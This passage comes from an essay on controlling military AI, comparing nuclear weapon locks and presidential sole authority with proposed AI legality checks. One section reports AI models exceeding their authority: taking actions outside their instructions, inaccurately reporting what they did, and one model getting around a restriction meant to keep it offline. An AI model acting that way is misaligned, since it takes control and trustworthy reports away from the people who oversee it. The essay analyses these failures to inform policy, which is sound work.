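The armed forces could apply the check only to a few serious actions, such as releasing a weapon. That would make it more like a lock and cause fewer false stops. But it would not cover much of the work a coup needs, such as drawing up lists of people to arrest. Even for weapons, there is little agreement on what role a person should have. Breaking Defense distinguishes people who approve each significant action ("in the loop") from people who watch and can step in ("on the loop"), and notes that many terms for autonomous weapons remain ambiguous.

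A code is also either right or wrong, while two competent people can disagree about whether an order is lawful. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of American nuclear launch authority, quotes an example from Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official. He thought a nuclear strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it saved 170 million Americans, provided the planners could show that it would. An AI system could compare those numbers without any legal skill, but judging whether the forecast was right would be difficult.

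The information needed to judge whether an order is lawful is mostly near the top of the chain of command. A launch crew in an underground bunker has almost no information about why an order came or whether an attack is under way, so it cannot tell whether the order is lawful and has to presume that it is. An AI system inside a missile or a drone would often be in the same position. A lock can sit inside the weapon because it only has to check a code. A legality check would probably work better at a headquarters with access to the warnings, maps and legal advice, but senior leaders would also have the most influence over it there.

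### Models that exceed their authority

Sandia's engineers could test a switch until they were satisfied, because it had one function and worked the same way every time. Current AI models still do things that nobody has authorized. In late September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers saw the model go beyond the tasks they had authorized without checking back. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

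OpenAI's newer model was better than its predecessor at finishing hard tasks but worse at doing only what users had authorized. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's explanation that it is difficult to keep a model within its permission while still letting it push through obstacles. This is close to the always/never problem, because users want a model that always finishes the work they authorize and never does anything else.

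Tests of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, gave similar results. The UK government's AI Security Institute put it through simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out attacks outside its instructions in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the still older GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.

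In some runs the testers told the model that anything not on a list was off limits. Sometimes the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently if it detected that it was in a simulation, so the percentages don't show how often it would do this in real use. But a model that assumes it may do whatever nobody has forbidden would be a bad judge of military authority.

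Stopping a model that exceeds its authority can also take time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A swarm of armed drones could do a lot of damage in that time.

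Better training may reduce these problems, but Stix and colleagues doubt that it can remove them. They argue that even if developers stopped models from pursuing the wrong goals, nobody could rule out ordinary malfunctions in advance. Oktenli's check outside the model could still hold back a weapon when the model malfunctioned, but a second model that judged legality would have the same kinds of fault.

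### Writers on the nuclear comparison

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use the history of nuclear arms control as a guide for military AI, partly because rival superpowers built ways to verify each other's conduct when the stakes were very high. They accept that the comparison is imperfect and cite three differences from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may be different by the time diplomats finish negotiating.

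Fujimoto and Benz also point out that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can measure whether an AI model will exceed its authority. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

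Other writers doubt that older technologies offer much guidance. Stix and colleagues searched defense, aviation, nuclear power and other fields for a definition of "loss of control" that would work for AI, but did not find one. In the nuclear field alone, the phrase can refer to a runaway chain reaction or to a lost radioactive source. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that certification procedures for conventional weapons help little with AI. The American Mind argues nearly the opposite, that autonomous weapons do not need a new framework because the armed forces already have one.

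These disagreements are mostly about how to build, test and regulate a control. The history of the locks is more useful for thinking about who should hold it. In the American nuclear system, that authority ultimately rests with the president.

### The president's sole authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. A PAL cannot stop a president from using them, because the president's order releases the codes.

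Knight-Boyle traces the president's power to decide on nuclear use to Truman. Truman had little part in drafting the order to bomb Hiroshima, which General Leslie Groves wrote and the secretary of war approved. He then took control of further use, partly to keep the decision away from a trigger-happy general. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the principle that the president decides. The power rests largely on policy and tradition, though lawyers usually defend it by pointing to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that logic did not require the president to have it, but that "history had given him this power."

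According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs joins a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president is fully informed, but he is not in the chain of command. If enemy missiles were already on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

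The codes on the president's card identify who is giving the order, but the equipment does not check whether the order is lawful or wise.

Presidents also took back authority they had once given to commanders. Until President Johnson changed them in 1968, standing instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The last known predelegation, for the air defense of North America, ended in 1992, and the Navy locked up its submarine captains' keys in 1997. Better communications made these changes easier, and the locks were part of the same long shift of power toward the president.

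The main restraint on a president is the people who receive the order. Military law requires them to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. An officer who wrongly refuses an order risks up to five years in confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. In practice only senior officers at a command center, and probably the head of Strategic Command, SAC's successor in nuclear matters, would know enough to object.

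General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that the officer should ask for more information rather than answer "no". The Congressional Research Service also expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

Officials have sometimes tried to add restraints on nuclear orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told officers to check with him or Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. In the final months of Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if such an order came. Neither instruction was binding. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, object that relying on disobedience "without clear legal backing" is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent.

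Knight-Boyle thinks a president who ordered a strike for no reason on an ordinary day would almost certainly fail. Weaver was more worried about a president who behaved erratically during a war, when the law allows much more and there is some military argument for almost any strike.

| Who wants to use a weapon improperly | Coded lock | AI authentication check | AI legality check |
|---|---|---|---|
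| A thief without the code or credentials | Stops him | Stops him | Could also stop him if it recognized the use as unlawful |
| A crew or commander acting without orders | Stops them if a higher headquarters holds the code | Stops them if the records show they lack authority | Stops them if it recognizes the act as unlawful |
| An impostor with a stolen code or credentials | Does not stop him | Does not stop him unless it uses other evidence | Stops only orders it recognizes as unlawful |
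| A president giving an unlawful order | Does not stop him | Does not stop him | Stops him if it recognizes the order as unlawful |

The last row explains why some researchers want a legality check, and also why a president might not.

### Why a leader might accept a check

Presidents had an obvious reason to want locks on their officers' weapons, but they have less reason to want machines that might refuse their orders. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher says that past nuclear reforms guarded against rogue commanders and accidents, while today's proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike by a president. She cites polling in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit that authority, but the bills have few cosponsors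 and she does not expect them to pass.

In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a commitment Dumbacher worked on for the American side. The agreement limits nuclear command but keeps the decision in the leaders' own hands, so it does not show that they would accept a check on themselves.

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 goes a little further in its wording. It requires AI to respect the chain of command, which it defines as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". An AI system that helped with an unlawful order would not fit that definition, but the memorandum does not require anyone to build AI that judges orders. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* assesses a policy that places accountability within the military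 chain of command and not with outside regulators. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, describing the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy law as "lip service".

Supporters of legality checks can reply that the checks would add no new limit on the president. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, and AI would only keep that duty in place as machines took over their work. A president who objected would have to explain why he wanted machines that would carry out orders soldiers must refuse. But officers rarely refuse, so a machine that always refused unlawful orders would be stricter than the people it replaced. Designers could make it behave more like Kehler's officer, who asks for more information and brings in other people. That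 would delay lawful orders, which matters in a missile attack but much less in a plan to surround a parliament.

A president would also benefit from a check on the thousands of officers who give orders in his name, because he has to answer for their unlawful orders. It would be as useful to him as the locks were to Kennedy. He might then ask for an exemption for his own orders, which would make the system work like a PAL again.

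A president who expects a rival to win the next election might also want limits that will still apply afterwards. This is a reasonable argument, but presidents have had the same reason to limit sole authority since 1948, and they have kept that authority.

Officers resisted the locks, which took power away from them, but they may be more willing to support a legality check in military AI because it might protect them. An officer who receives a doubtful order risks punishment if he refuses and may also risk it if he obeys. A system that stopped the order and recorded why would give him a reason to pause. He may still dislike having his own orders checked, so his support would probably depend on how often the system made mistakes.

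### Who would build the check

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch. American officials now have a similar worry about American companies. Trump's memorandum orders agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. It also bars suppliers from materially changing the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

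Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), describes these as contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The dispute with Anthropic was the best-known such case.

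A company's legality check might break this rule because it could prevent use of the system. A check that the government had approved and could change would fit the text more easily, so the rule favors checks that the government can switch off, even though they are supposed to restrain it.

One remedy would be to divide control, as the Navy does when two groups each set half of a submarine safe's combination. The Pentagon could own the check but need the consent of a court or a congressional committee to change it. Trump's memorandum does not provide for this, and a president might object that the arrangement would give outsiders a say in military operations.

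Company control has its own problems, because voters cannot remove a company's executives and a company can change its terms for commercial reasons. An officer who distrusts a supplier's judgment may therefore accept the same limit if Congress imposes it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the law should set the limits on military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone.

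The memorandum also tells agencies to buy models from several suppliers. This could make a hidden switch less dangerous, because no single company could disable everything, and models from different companies could check one another's work. But it would also let the Pentagon replace a supplier that insisted on a legality check with one that did not.

An ally that bought American military AI would have more to worry about. It might fear that Washington could turn the system off and that the system would apply American law to the ally's orders. France avoided both problems with its locks by learning the principles and building its own. Few countries could build a leading AI model, but many more could build the mechanism that controls what the model may do. An ally that used Oktenli's design could keep the keys and the release mechanism at home. That would protect it from a model that acted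 without permission, but not from the maker disabling the model.
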